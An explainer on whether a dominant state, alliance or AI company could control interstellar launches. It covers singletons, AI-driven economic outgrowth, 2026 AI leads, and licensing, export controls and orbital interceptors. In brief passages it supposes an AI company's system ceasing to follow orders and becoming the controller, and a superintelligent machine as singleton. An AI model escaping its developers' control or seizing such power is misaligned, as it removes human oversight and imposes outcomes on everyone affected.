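# Control of interstellar launch by a dominant power or leading AI developer

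## What it means for one actor to control interstellar launch

An interstellar launch is the departure from the Solar System of a craft able to found a self-sustaining, self-reproducing settlement elsewhere. It is distinct from a rocket launch from Earth's surface, though many of those would probably come first. Launch control is the ability to decide whether and when anyone makes an interstellar launch, and to enforce that decision. Nobody can make such a launch yet, but several writers on humanity's long-run future think the first few could determine who holds most of the reachable universe, and some of them want a deliberate decision before the first craft leaves. Governments might make that decision by agreement. If they don't, a dominant actor could make it instead, meaning a state, alliance, company or AI system strong enough to impose launch control without anyone else's consent.

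### Why a launch may be final

The first craft would probably not carry living people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a "seed" with just enough information and growth machinery to start a new civilisation. It estimates that about 10 billion galaxies are reachable, each with around 100 billion stars, and that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of light speed would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. At that speed each probe carries about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy, so the whole fleet carries 5.5 × 10²⁷ joules. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, so the fleet's energy equals about 14 seconds of its output. The real requirement would be higher, because a launcher would waste a good deal of energy and the probes must also slow down on arrival. Still, the estimate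 suggests that energy would not hold back a civilisation able to collect sunlight on that scale.

Recalling such a craft looks almost impossible. Suppose its owners change their minds after a year and send a recall order by radio. The order gains on the probe at only 1% of light speed, so it would need another 99 years to reach it in flight, and it would work only if the builders had made the probe obey such orders. By then, other probes from the same fleet could have reached the nearest ten star systems, a trip of about a decade, and begun to copy themselves. *Space governance*, a profile from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, compares the process to an acorn that grows into an oak and drops more acorns. A single early burst of probes might therefore settle most of the places that anyone ever will.

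Other actors may not be able to undo the result by force either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes star systems as probably defence-dominant, meaning that holding one takes far fewer resources than capturing it. If so, whoever reaches a star system first keeps it, and the first division of the stars becomes permanent. That would be a lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely.

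According to *Space races settling the universe fast*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, when two groups of the same species race to settle the universe, the one with more resources pre-empts the other completely, provided each can see what the other is doing. An early launch by a small group might therefore decide very little. But the larger group has to notice the launch in time and respond with its own, which also defeats any effort to make everyone wait.

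### Why a wait needs an enforcer

The best-known proposal for waiting is the "long reflection", a period in which humanity would first bring the risk of extinction very low and then take its time to work out what is worth doing with the universe. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, the economist Robin Hanson reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suggests a length of centuries or more, and William MacAskill perhaps a million years. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that careful planning would find valuable options that are not obvious, avoid moral errors as serious as spreading slavery to the stars, and keep competition from consuming most of the value.

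If ten groups can launch, a wait of this kind ends for everybody as soon as one of them does, even if the other nine hold back. *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government* argues for the position in its title on the ground that the speed of light would permanently split humanity into factions that no government could manage. Another Forethought essay, *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), has a similar worry, that punishment cannot deter crimes that a neighbouring galaxy might learn of only after millions of years. It proposes putting a superintelligent enforcer aboard every departing probe, and delaying departures while people settle the enforcer's rules. The scheme depends on somebody in the Solar System being able to hold back a probe that has no enforcer aboard.

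Critics have objected to this dependence. Hanson argues that preventing irreversible change for centuries would take coordination intrusive enough to be called world government, and that people might grow so used to the halt that it never ended. He quotes the writer Felix Stocker, who thinks the project would need "perhaps a global government, or a global hegemon". *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* objects that the plan forbids settlement until humanity reaches moral maturity, which would eventually cap the resources available to everyone. *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, argues that the long reflection is liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal once implemented.

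These objections apply more strongly to a general freeze on change than to a hold on launches alone. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and a ban on one kind of spacecraft could be such a case. Ord, too, would prefer only the minimum of binding international constraints to a single world state. But even a narrow ban has to bind everyone who can build the craft, and 80,000 Hours warns that serious delays sometimes need more agreement between countries than is possible. A hegemon is relevant here because it could enforce a ban without that agreement.

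### The singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, supplied the standard term, "singleton", for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

The definition applies regardless of how the agency came to power or whether anyone likes it. Bostrom counts a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nothing else can threaten as possible singletons. Even a moral code could qualify if it spread to everyone and enforced itself. All of these could solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom's list of such problems includes a space colonisation race that burns up the resources at stake, an outcome that Hanson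 had modelled in 1998. A world government with real powers and a conqueror would both have this ability, but they would gain power differently, and Bostrom notes that creating a singleton by force could be damaging and risky while opponents still have significant power.

A government of the whole Earth would not meet the definition of a singleton if independent colonies existed within its reach. A singleton could therefore lose its status if even one launch escaped its control, so any singleton has an interest in controlling launches, whatever its philosophical views.

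An actor that could create a singleton alone has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is superiority great enough to allow complete world domination. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have won the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the ability to destroy. North Korea is an example discussed in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi's paper on whether competition will decide the long-run future. Its economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. A country in that position cannot rule anyone else, but it might be able to make a stronger power hesitate to stop its spacecraft.

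Launch control is in one way less demanding than domination, because an actor could stop every departing craft without interfering in other countries' taxes, courts or wars. Whether anyone could gain and keep such a narrow superiority, most plausibly through a lead in AI, is a separate question.

### Capability, legal authority and legitimacy

A controller needs capability, the physical means to find a launch and stop it. It may also have legal authority, a rule that gives it the right to decide, and legitimacy, which is roughly whether the people under its decisions have good reason to accept them as its to make. An actor can easily have some of these without the others. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a recognised role in policing the spread of nuclear weapons, but Assadi points out that global bodies of this sort cannot use force against a state that defies them. The agency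 can do little more than withhold its help with civilian nuclear power. A conqueror could have the capability but lack both authority and legitimacy. If it wrote itself a law, it would have authority of a kind, but its subjects would still regard it as a usurper.

Present law gives nobody authority over launches as such, and no international body licenses departures. The main instrument is the Outer Space Treaty, in force since October 1967 (United Nations, 2002). Article I makes outer space free for all states to explore and use without discrimination, with free access to all areas of celestial bodies. Article II bars states from appropriating outer space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by occupation or by any other means. Article VI makes each state responsible for its national activities in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise the activities of its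 companies and other private bodies there. A state worried that another's plans could cause harmful interference can do no more than request consultation under Article IX.

The Outer Space Treaty sets no limit on how far from Earth it applies, and Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, concludes that existing law likely covers crewed and uncrewed missions to other stars. Under Article VIII, the state that registered a craft keeps jurisdiction over it and its crew, so a settlement ship orbiting another star would still legally be under the jurisdiction of a government several light-years away. Before departure, permission depends on the laws of individual countries, which already compete for space business. 80,000 Hours mentions that Luxembourg wrote its space-mining law to attract foreign companies. A launch company refused permission in one country might similarly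 apply in another. A dominant actor that turned back other countries' craft would close that gap, but doing so would be hard to reconcile with Article I.

### Who might hold launch control

A single state would make launch decisions through its own government and enforce them with its own forces. It already has authority over its own companies under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, but not over other countries' companies.

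An alliance, meaning a group of states that pool their strength and decide together, is a dominant actor if it imposes its decisions on other countries, even if it has forty members. Its members can lawfully coordinate their own launch permissions, but they cannot license or forbid launches on behalf of countries outside the alliance, which have no vote in its decisions.

An AI developer, in this context, is a company whose AI systems make it strong enough to impose launch control itself. The law gives such a company no authority over others, and the company would need its own government's permission even to operate in space. If its AI stopped following its orders, the AI would be the controller, a possibility that Bostrom's definition already covers. Private predominance in space is plausible. Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* reports that Starlink, the satellite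 network of the rocket company SpaceX, accounts for about two-thirds of all active satellites, more than all countries combined. However, stopping everyone else's spacecraft would require far more capability than operating most of the satellites.

All of these can be compared with a world body created by treaty and open to every state, with a stated decision rule, powers of inspection, and accountable officers. No such body exists for launches. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, suggests beginning with a stronger United Nations role in space or a dedicated World Space Agency, and thinks the same logic leads on to federal government within and between planets. The 1979 Moon Agreement is a discouraging precedent, because it set fairly demanding rules on natural resources in space and the biggest space powers stayed out of it. A world body could have a better claim to decide than any conqueror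 and still be unable to stop a launch.

### Where a hegemon fits among the alternatives to competition

Assadi's paper relates this choice to the idea of an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming may have been an example. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, and over thousands of years they won the fights over territory. In space, settlers who spend resources on anything besides making more settlers would slowly lose ground to those who do nothing else.

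Any of three conditions might prevent this. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a ruler. The fishers of Alanya in Turkey, for example, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day, and policed the scheme themselves. A strong defensive advantage could also let communities ignore their competitors, as some hunter-gatherers on remote islands did until farming peoples had ships good enough to reach them.

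Assadi turns the scheme into a lower bound on probability. Write G for world government, M for multilateral coordination and D for defensive advantage. If competition decides the future whenever all three are missing, then, leaving aside extinction and AI takeover,

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no G) × P(no M, given no G) × P(no D, given neither G nor M).

Someone who gives each of the three factors a probability of one half must accept at least a one-in-eight chance that nobody chooses the future. Dismissing that possibility requires being very confident about at least one of the factors.

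Hegemonic control belongs under the first condition. Assadi describes two routes to world government, consent and conquest, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also says that a country or coalition much more powerful than the rest of the world combined could become its government in fact. The fit is imperfect because Assadi uses Max Weber's definition of the state, which requires a successful claim to the monopoly of *legitimate* violence, and a conqueror who is only feared may not meet it. A power that policed only departures would be a world government for that purpose alone. An alliance is even harder to classify, because its members coordinate with each other while their control over everyone else is closer to conquest. Assadi concedes that the boundary is fuzzy and cannot say whether the United States was one state or several under the Articles of Confederation.

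Defensive advantage is a poor substitute for launch control. It would protect settlers from one another after they arrive, but it also makes arriving first more valuable, which intensifies the race to leave. Some dangers would also get past any defence. Forethought's essay gives the speculative example of a reckless civilisation triggering a collapse of the vacuum, which would destroy everything in a bubble that grows at the speed of light.

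The remaining options are agreement or a ruler, and a ruler might well stop the race. But Assadi would count humanity as having chosen its future even if only "some group of humans" had set the goals of the AI systems that preserve it. The race could end and a very small group could still make a bad choice for its own benefit. It therefore matters whether a dominant actor able to stop every other launch would also restrain itself, and how its control would compare with a world body's in the risk of deciding wrongly, the room for abuse, and how long it could last.

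## How one actor could gain decisive superiority through AI

States have usually gained power over others by conquest or the threat of it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an openly speculative essay by Tom Davidson, examines a peaceful route, in which the country that leads in AI grows until every other economy is negligible beside its own. That country would not need to attack anyone or break any international norm, and it would end up with the resources to build whatever launch control requires. Davidson deliberately sets aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this, which is a large omission because some of them have nuclear weapons.

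### Growth that favours the larger economy

Economies have recently grown more or less exponentially, doubling about every thirty years. Two countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same relative size, so if American output is eight times British output today, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI and robots that can do people's mental and physical work. A country with AGI can spend its output on chips and robots, which are in effect new workers. Those workers produce more output, which pays for more workers, and growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

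The essay models this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time, and k sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment equals k times current output, so an economy that is 50% larger also grows 50% faster. Output heads towards infinity as t approaches 1/(kY₀), the curve's asymptote, and a larger economy gets there sooner.

Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40, with k set so that the larger one initially grows at 3% a year and the smaller at 2%. The leader's asymptote is then about 33 years away and the follower's is 50. After 30 years, the leader is 90% of the way to its asymptote and its output is 60/(1 − 0.9) = 600. The follower is 60% of the way to its own, so its output is 40/(1 − 0.6) = 100. The leader's share of total output has risen from 60% to 86%. Three years later, the leader is 99% of the way, the outputs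 are 6,000 and about 118, and the leader's share is 98%. During those three years, the leader's growth rate rises from 30% to 300% a year, while the follower's stays below 6%.

Infinite output is impossible, so the equation can describe only a stretch of growth before physical limits take over. Even that stretch may be hard to achieve. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (in Forethought's *Our research*) shows that growth towards an asymptote requires the time for each trip around the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. If robots always need at least a month to build more robots, output can't follow this curve to the end. A leader could also pull away, though more slowly, under another kind of growth Ord describes, which is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. Davidson estimates that economic output would eventually have to double every couple of years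 for one country to become nearly the whole world economy, and that mature technology might allow it to double in weeks.

The follower's output in this example has almost tripled, and a country with 2% of world output might still be able to afford an interstellar probe. A one-kilogram probe at 99% of light speed carries roughly as much energy as humanity now uses in eight hours. Outgrowing the follower would give the leader the means to stop such a probe, but the leader would still have to use them.

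### Trade, suppliers, copying and precedent

The calculation treats each country as a closed economy. Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single unit, so the other countries could respond to a breakaway leader by trading with each other. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If every country gained AGI at once and the other 75% formed a bloc, the bloc would outgrow the United States. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output before it can refuse to trade with the rest of the world and still outgrow it.

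Davidson thinks the United States could pass half of world output through its lead in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Since a 25% share cannot itself rise eightfold, the increase can be applied to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, or 73% of world output. China might pass half instead if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, needs a huge industrial build-up. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

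Even a country with most of the world's output depends on foreign suppliers. Essential steps in chip-making take place in many countries, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of what remains, so it would keep outgrowing the others. If output is doubling every year or faster, the loss might not last long. The leader could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to get a trade deal that preserves its advantage. But the suppliers have bargaining power too. A company like ASML could demand a large share of the gains, or wait a few months and work with the second-placed country.

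Davidson is more worried about copying. The leader has to discover new technology, while the countries behind it can imitate, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing how performance improved with more computation at the time of use, and that alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. A government could ban sales of AI services abroad, but its own companies would lose a great deal of money, because AI labour is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. In Davidson's example, German workers follow instructions from American AI systems to build better robots in German factories. Those robots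 are then in Germany, where they build more robots.

Copying may be too slow to let rivals keep up, because people take a foreign robot apart at human speed. If AI has made the leader's research a hundred times faster, a rival that needs six months to copy a product falls behind by the equivalent of fifty years of research at the old pace, and the product is probably obsolete by then. This argument is much weaker if the rival has comparable AI, which would speed up its work too. The rival might rent that AI from one of the leader's own companies, unless those companies or their government prevented it.

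Davidson concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. American companies compete with each other and currently have no such common purpose. An American-led alliance might try this by extending its export controls on AI chips until it outgrew authoritarian countries, and a Chinese-led bloc could try to do the same to the alliance. A small group that had taken over the leading state in a coup might also try.

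After an alliance succeeds, a majority of its members could use the same strategy against the rest. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of output. Any 51 of them can trade among themselves and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to form the first alliance. Davidson suggests that a shared ideology or binding commitments made credible by AI could hold the winners together, and that a single country's government could forbid part of its economy to break away. The last option seems the most secure, and it makes a state a more stable candidate for launch control than an alliance, whose members could later split over who may launch.

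### Making a temporary lead permanent

A technological lead lasts only until the leader reaches the limits of what is possible, after which others can catch up. Davidson's second route to dominance, collecting far more of the Sun's energy, would prevent them from doing so. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches Earth, so a country that collected most of the rest could raise its output about a billionfold if it had enough raw materials.

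Suppose the United States has 90% of world output when collecting sunlight on a large scale becomes possible, and it takes 90% of the sunlight. Its share is the same, but now rests on a physical resource that nobody can copy. Davidson thinks a country that controlled more than 99.9% of the Solar System's resources could plausibly then take control of everything beyond the Solar System.

It is less clear that sunlight could make a country dominant in the first place, and Davidson leaves the question open. With 60% of world output, the United States might get only 60% of the sunlight, especially if other countries realised that letting it take everything would put them in its power. It could get a larger share if the first country to arrive had a large advantage, or if it could credibly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty.

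### Could one AI company do it?

A company would face a much harder task, because it starts with a tiny share of the world's factories and machines. In Davidson's scenario, a company automates AI research before anyone else and makes rapid progress. It then uses its lead to monopolise the best AI, perhaps by buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable regulation or sabotaging its rivals. This would give it control of nearly all the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality.

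It still needs more than half of the world's physical capital, and it needs it before somebody else builds an equally good AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, far too much to buy. Davidson generously gives the company $1 trillion of machines and nine more months of monopoly. If the machines can build copies of themselves every month, then

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion,

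and the company has outgrown everyone else.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time and on how long the company has. With one month less, it would have $256 trillion, well short of its target. If machines doubled every two months, it would reach only about $23 trillion in the nine months. When Davidson wrote the essay, the estimate was that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI, which would give the company $1.7 trillion. A later addition to the essay argues that the relevant starting point is the much more capable AI that exists after an intelligence explosion in software, when AI improves AI at an accelerating pace, and that such AI might make machines double fast enough.

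A company's one advantage over a country is that its technology would leak less easily, because it can refuse every sale that would help a competitor. Davidson still judges the scenario unlikely, though "strikingly plausible", because the company would need the monopoly, the self-copying machines and a government that does not intervene.

The last condition looks the hardest to meet. Industrial strength on this scale is easy to turn into weapons, so the company's government would have very strong national-security reasons to act. It could bring an antitrust case, tax the profits or take the company over. Davidson expects the company to fight in court, lobby hard, warn that disruption would wreck the economy and try to make officials dependent on its services. If that worked, the company and the government might be so closely involved that it would be hard to tell which controlled launches.

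### When leads grow and when they shrink

Davidson's equation assumes that growth produces further growth. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, uses a model in which a lead can also fade. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower, each a country or a bloc, in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, and the hardware they have to run it. The leader starts 3 to 24 months ahead. Imitation and diffusion then narrow the gaps, while various feedbacks widen them.

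With plentiful hardware, the core of the model reduces to two equations. Write T for the technology gap and D for the deployment gap, both on a logarithmic scale:

dT/dt = bD − rT

dD/dt = cT − sD.

Here b measures how much the leader learns from using its AI widely, and c measures how strongly improvements in its AI encourage wider use. r and s are the rates at which each gap closes by itself. For example, an r of 0.14 a year would halve the technology gap in about five years.

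Sytsma finds three ways for a lead to become self-reinforcing:

- In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. The rate r is then negative, and the technology gap widens by itself.
- In a development flywheel, both gaps would close if left alone, but deployment improves the technology and the technology increases deployment faster than imitation can catch up. The condition is bc > rs. One of Sytsma's examples has b = c = 0.9 and r = s = 0.2, so 0.81 far exceeds 0.04 and the lead grows.
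- In a hardware moat, chips, data centres or electricity are scarce. The leader spends its higher income on more of them, which lets it deploy more AI, learn more and earn more.

Because nobody knows the true parameter values, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The gap eventually closed in about 20% of them. In 39% to 62%, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A leader that far ahead, investing a tenth of its output in hardware, would spend as much in a year as the follower's entire economy produced in ten. In the remaining runs, the gap grew so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

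These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges chosen. Sytsma let the technology feedback vary evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 runs, or five-eighths of the total, had an intelligence explosion built in. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) came from that group. Only 82 came from the other 1,500 or so, 80 of them through the hardware moat and two through the flywheel. Without an intelligence explosion, then, extreme dominance appeared in roughly one run in eighteen. For someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen, the model is evidence that a decisive lead is possible but uncommon.

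Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The strongest policy, which cut the leader's access to advanced chips and slowed its construction of hardware, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 12% of the cases with one. Limiting the spread of the leader's AI to other markets was much less effective. Acting earlier generally helped more than acting more forcefully later. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to the hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without, though a few runs took only three years. A state that wanted to keep its freedom to launch might therefore have to act years before anyone could build an interstellar craft.

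The model leaves out alliances, third countries and military force, and assumes that AGI works reliably and stays under control. Sytsma says explicitly that a decisive economic advantage doesn't imply an ability to coerce anyone.

### Earth, the Solar System and the galaxy

Jordan Stone, a researcher on space governance, has proposed three stages at which one actor could take control of humanity's long-run future. On Earth, it could do so with the most powerful AI or with self-copying machines. If nobody does, the contest moves to the Solar System, where the competitors vie for a Dyson swarm, a huge collection of solar panels orbiting the Sun. If nobody wins there either, they race for the galaxy. Stone's rough guess is that the first stage determines about 70% of the outcome, the second 30% and the third almost nothing.

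The third stage matters so little because leaving the Solar System takes so much energy. An actor that set out for the nearest star without a swarm would need rockets, which are slow and extremely costly, or lasers, which a rival in control of the Solar System could block. An actor that built the swarm first could send craft to thousands of stars and would be well placed to stop anyone else's. On this view, whoever wins the second stage also gains control of interstellar launch.

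Stone argues that a small head start in building solar panels in space could give one actor decisive superiority. The panels power asteroid mining, which supplies material for more panels. In one published plan, a builder collects 99% of its material in the last 4 years of a 31-year project. Stone calculates that after four years of such growth, the first builder would have about 80 times its original panel area, so a rival starting then would need $40 billion to match an initial investment of $500 million. The builder might pass for an ordinary mining company at first, although Stone gives only about a 20% chance that anyone could conceal such a project, and not for long. The builder could also put its panels closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's.

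Some critics object that anyone able to build self-copying industry in space could also build it on Earth, so every country with the technology would already be growing as fast as it could, and none would sit idle for a year while another got ahead. Another objection is that there may be so much room for growth on Earth that somebody becomes dominant before space matters. Stone answers that a weaker country could overtake a stronger one by investing heavily in space while the stronger one concentrated on Earth.

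Another critic finds the whole scheme far-fetched because most of the necessary technology doesn't exist, and developing it would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could hide. Critics have also called Stone's estimate that a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years to build arbitrary, including some who think it too slow. A colony of a billion kilograms that doubled every month would reach the mass of Mercury in only about four years. Stone concedes that the range is subjective.

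In a study with Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse, Stone is more cautious about the second stage. The three estimate only about a 5% chance that growth in space would give the first mover a decisive strategic advantage, according to Forethought's summary.

### How large the leads were in late 2026

No country or company was close to any of these thresholds in late 2026. That November, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the leading American laboratories were six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts. Reports disagreed about whether the gap was narrowing. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was catching up. By the end of November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) had reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation,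 the practice of training one model on another's outputs, might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

The difference in computing power is much larger. Wang puts US capacity at roughly seven times China's. Avi Parrack, in an analysis listed by Forethought, puts the figure for AI computing at about nine times and considers it the main American advantage, more important than a lead of a few months. As AI takes over research, the extra chips allow faster research and far more AI workers. Parrack argues that the United States could therefore probably slow its frontier research for safety without losing its lead, unless something else went wrong at the same time, such as a failure of export controls.

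On Davidson's account, though, the threshold is half of the world's output, and computing power is only one of the things that contribute to output. Even with nine times China's computing power, the United States has about a quarter of the world economy, and will until AI can do much more of the world's work. Its computing lead could also shrink. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but called the lead fragile because electricity supply, permits and political opposition were holding back American construction while China mobilised to catch up.

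Davidson's allied route already has some support within the AI industry. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and urges the United States and its allies not to make it easier for China's government to catch up. That is far from a plan to outgrow the rest of the world, but such a plan would depend on the kind of restriction Anthropic favours.

Individual companies were much further from dominance than the United States as a whole. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, using 2025 figures, puts Google's share of the world's advanced computing power at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. Dividing computing power among companies weakens a national advantage, because a model's quality depends on how much computing power goes into a single project. In the forecast, China pools most of its 15% share in one national project, which would put that project on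 a par with the largest American companies. Google would have to more than triple its share to hold half of the world's total.

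## How launches could be refused or stopped

The first interstellar craft, or at least the first machines that build one, would probably start on the ground. Their owners would need a licence, parts from suppliers and a rocket. The rocket would then fly under power for several minutes and cross crowded orbits on its way to the Moon, an asteroid or an orbit around the Sun. A controller could step in at any of these points. Refusing a licence costs almost nothing but stops only owners who obey. Force can also stop those who don't, but it is expensive and becomes harder to use as the craft gets further from Earth.

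### Permission and supply

Governments already decide who may send what into space. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses rocket launches and reviews their payloads, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the radios that satellites carry. Such a regulator could refuse an interstellar craft without new technology, but it would first have to recognise one. Payload reviews rely heavily on what the owner declares, and if a seed can weigh as little as a kilogram, it would fit inside an ordinary satellite.

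A refusal can also fail when the regulator knows exactly what it is refusing. Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, wanted to test four communications satellites, each ten centimetres square and less than three thick. In December 2017 the FCC turned the company down because it doubted that tracking networks could follow such small objects. Swarm launched all four anyway on 12 January 2018, on an Indian rocket that also carried other customers' satellites. The FCC investigated, and in December 2018 Swarm agreed to pay $900,000. The FCC later approved the company's network, and SpaceX bought Swarm in 2021.

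India launched the satellites for Swarm, a paying customer, and not to defy the United States. The payload lacked its American licence, but nobody between California and the launch pad stopped it. The FCC had real power over Swarm but used it eleven months after the satellites had left. Enforcement after launch is enough for a company that hopes to stay in business, but it would be useless against a craft already on its way to another star.

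Closing this gap would require either every country with rockets to check for the same approval or one actor to own nearly all the rockets. The second is somewhat plausible. In Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), the two guests discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its giant Starship rocket is flying. The US government could then refuse nearly everyone, although it would depend on one private company to do so. But the other 1% would still include complete rockets, so a near-monopoly would stop a project that has to lift thousands of tonnes but do little against one that lifts a small seed payload and builds everything else from asteroid rock.

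Export controls act earlier, by restricting the parts and knowledge needed to build a rocket. Since 1987 the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among supplier countries, has restricted sales of rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, because a rocket that lifts a satellite can also deliver a warhead. In 1992, for example, the United States imposed sanctions over a Russian sale of hydrogen-burning engines to India's space agency, and the next year Russia agreed to supply finished engines without the technology to make them. India developed its own engine and first flew it successfully in January 2014. The restriction may have delayed India by many years, and a delay that long could be decisive if AI speeds up growth as much as Davidson expects. A controller that wanted to stop launches indefinitely would need stronger measures.

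A leader could also make space more expensive for its rivals, without refusing or attacking anyone, by taking scarce assets first. It might fill the most useful orbits with data centres or claim the best sites on the Moon. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, call this soft lock-out and estimate that it would add $49–73 billion to the roughly $1 trillion cost of building a comparable presence in space. A rival prepared to spend a trillion dollars is unlikely to give up over another 5–7%, and one that wanted only to send a single craft out of the Solar System might be barely affected.

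### The minutes available for an interception

In the same study, hard lock-out means keeping others out of space by force. The study concentrates on space-based interceptors, orbiting weapons that ram a rocket while its engines are still burning. The engineering comes from missile defence, where this period is called the boost phase. A missile is easiest to find then because it has a bright plume and has not yet released its warheads and decoys.

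Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, works out how little time this leaves. A modern solid-fuelled intercontinental missile burns for about 180 seconds. Early-warning satellites can't reliably detect it for the first 30 seconds or so, until it has climbed to about 7 kilometres. The defence needs another 15 seconds of tracking to estimate where an interceptor could meet it, so the earliest possible shot comes at 45 seconds, with no time for anyone to decide whether to take it. Wright thinks that firing so early would be unwise. The missile moves less than 10 kilometres during those 15 seconds of tracking, which reveals little about where it is going, and it may not be a serious threat. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision puts the shot at 75 seconds. The interceptor must also hit at least 5 seconds before the engines stop, or the warhead will have almost all the speed it needs. That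 leaves

180 − 75 − 5 = 100 seconds.

An interceptor that accelerates at 15 times Earth's gravity and gains 6.6 kilometres per second can travel about 510 kilometres from its place in orbit in 100 seconds. Because it orbits at nearly 8 kilometres per second, an interceptor that passes directly over a launch site will be out of range about a minute later, and another must be arriving by then. A circle with a radius of 500 kilometres covers about one seven-hundredth of the shell in which the interceptors orbit. If they are spread evenly, roughly 700 must be in orbit for an average of one to be within range of any given site.

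Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, turn this into estimates of size and cost. Their model comes from a 1990 proposal for defending against Soviet missiles, and amounts to

N = 4nR² sin L / (vt + r)².

Here N is the number of interceptors in orbit, n the number of missiles launched together, R the Earth's radius, and L the highest latitude the system has to cover. An interceptor's speed is v, t is the time between firing it and the last useful moment to hit, and r is the radius of the area from which the missiles come. The number of interceptors needed rises in proportion to the size of the salvo and falls with the square of the distance an interceptor can cover, so halving the available time roughly quadruples the constellation.

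The table gives their results for interceptors that gain 4 kilometres per second, fired 30 seconds after launch.

| Target | Missiles launched together | Last useful hit, seconds after launch | Interceptors in orbit | Initial cost | Yearly upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean mobile missiles, assumed fast-burning | 4 | 100 | 5,646 | $24 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Densest Chinese silo field | 110 | 190 | 27,319 | $118 billion | $23.5 billion |
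| Russian Sarmat missiles | 34 | 345 | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2.3 billion |

The constellation for the Russian case looks small only because the estimate treats a hit up to 100 seconds after the engines stop as a success, and by then the missile may have released most of its warheads. All three constellations provide one interceptor per missile, and allowing a second shot at each missile would double their size. For comparison, SpaceX's Starlink network has about 10,500 satellites.

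The estimated costs are probably far too low. Lair and colleagues assume $1.3 million per interceptor, which they call the extreme low end, while the ramming vehicle on an existing American ground-based interceptor costs about $60 million in today's money. Satellites in such low orbits last only about five years, so about a fifth of the constellation needs replacing every year. Scientific American reports that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress, calculated that stopping ten missiles launched almost together would take about 7,800 interceptors.

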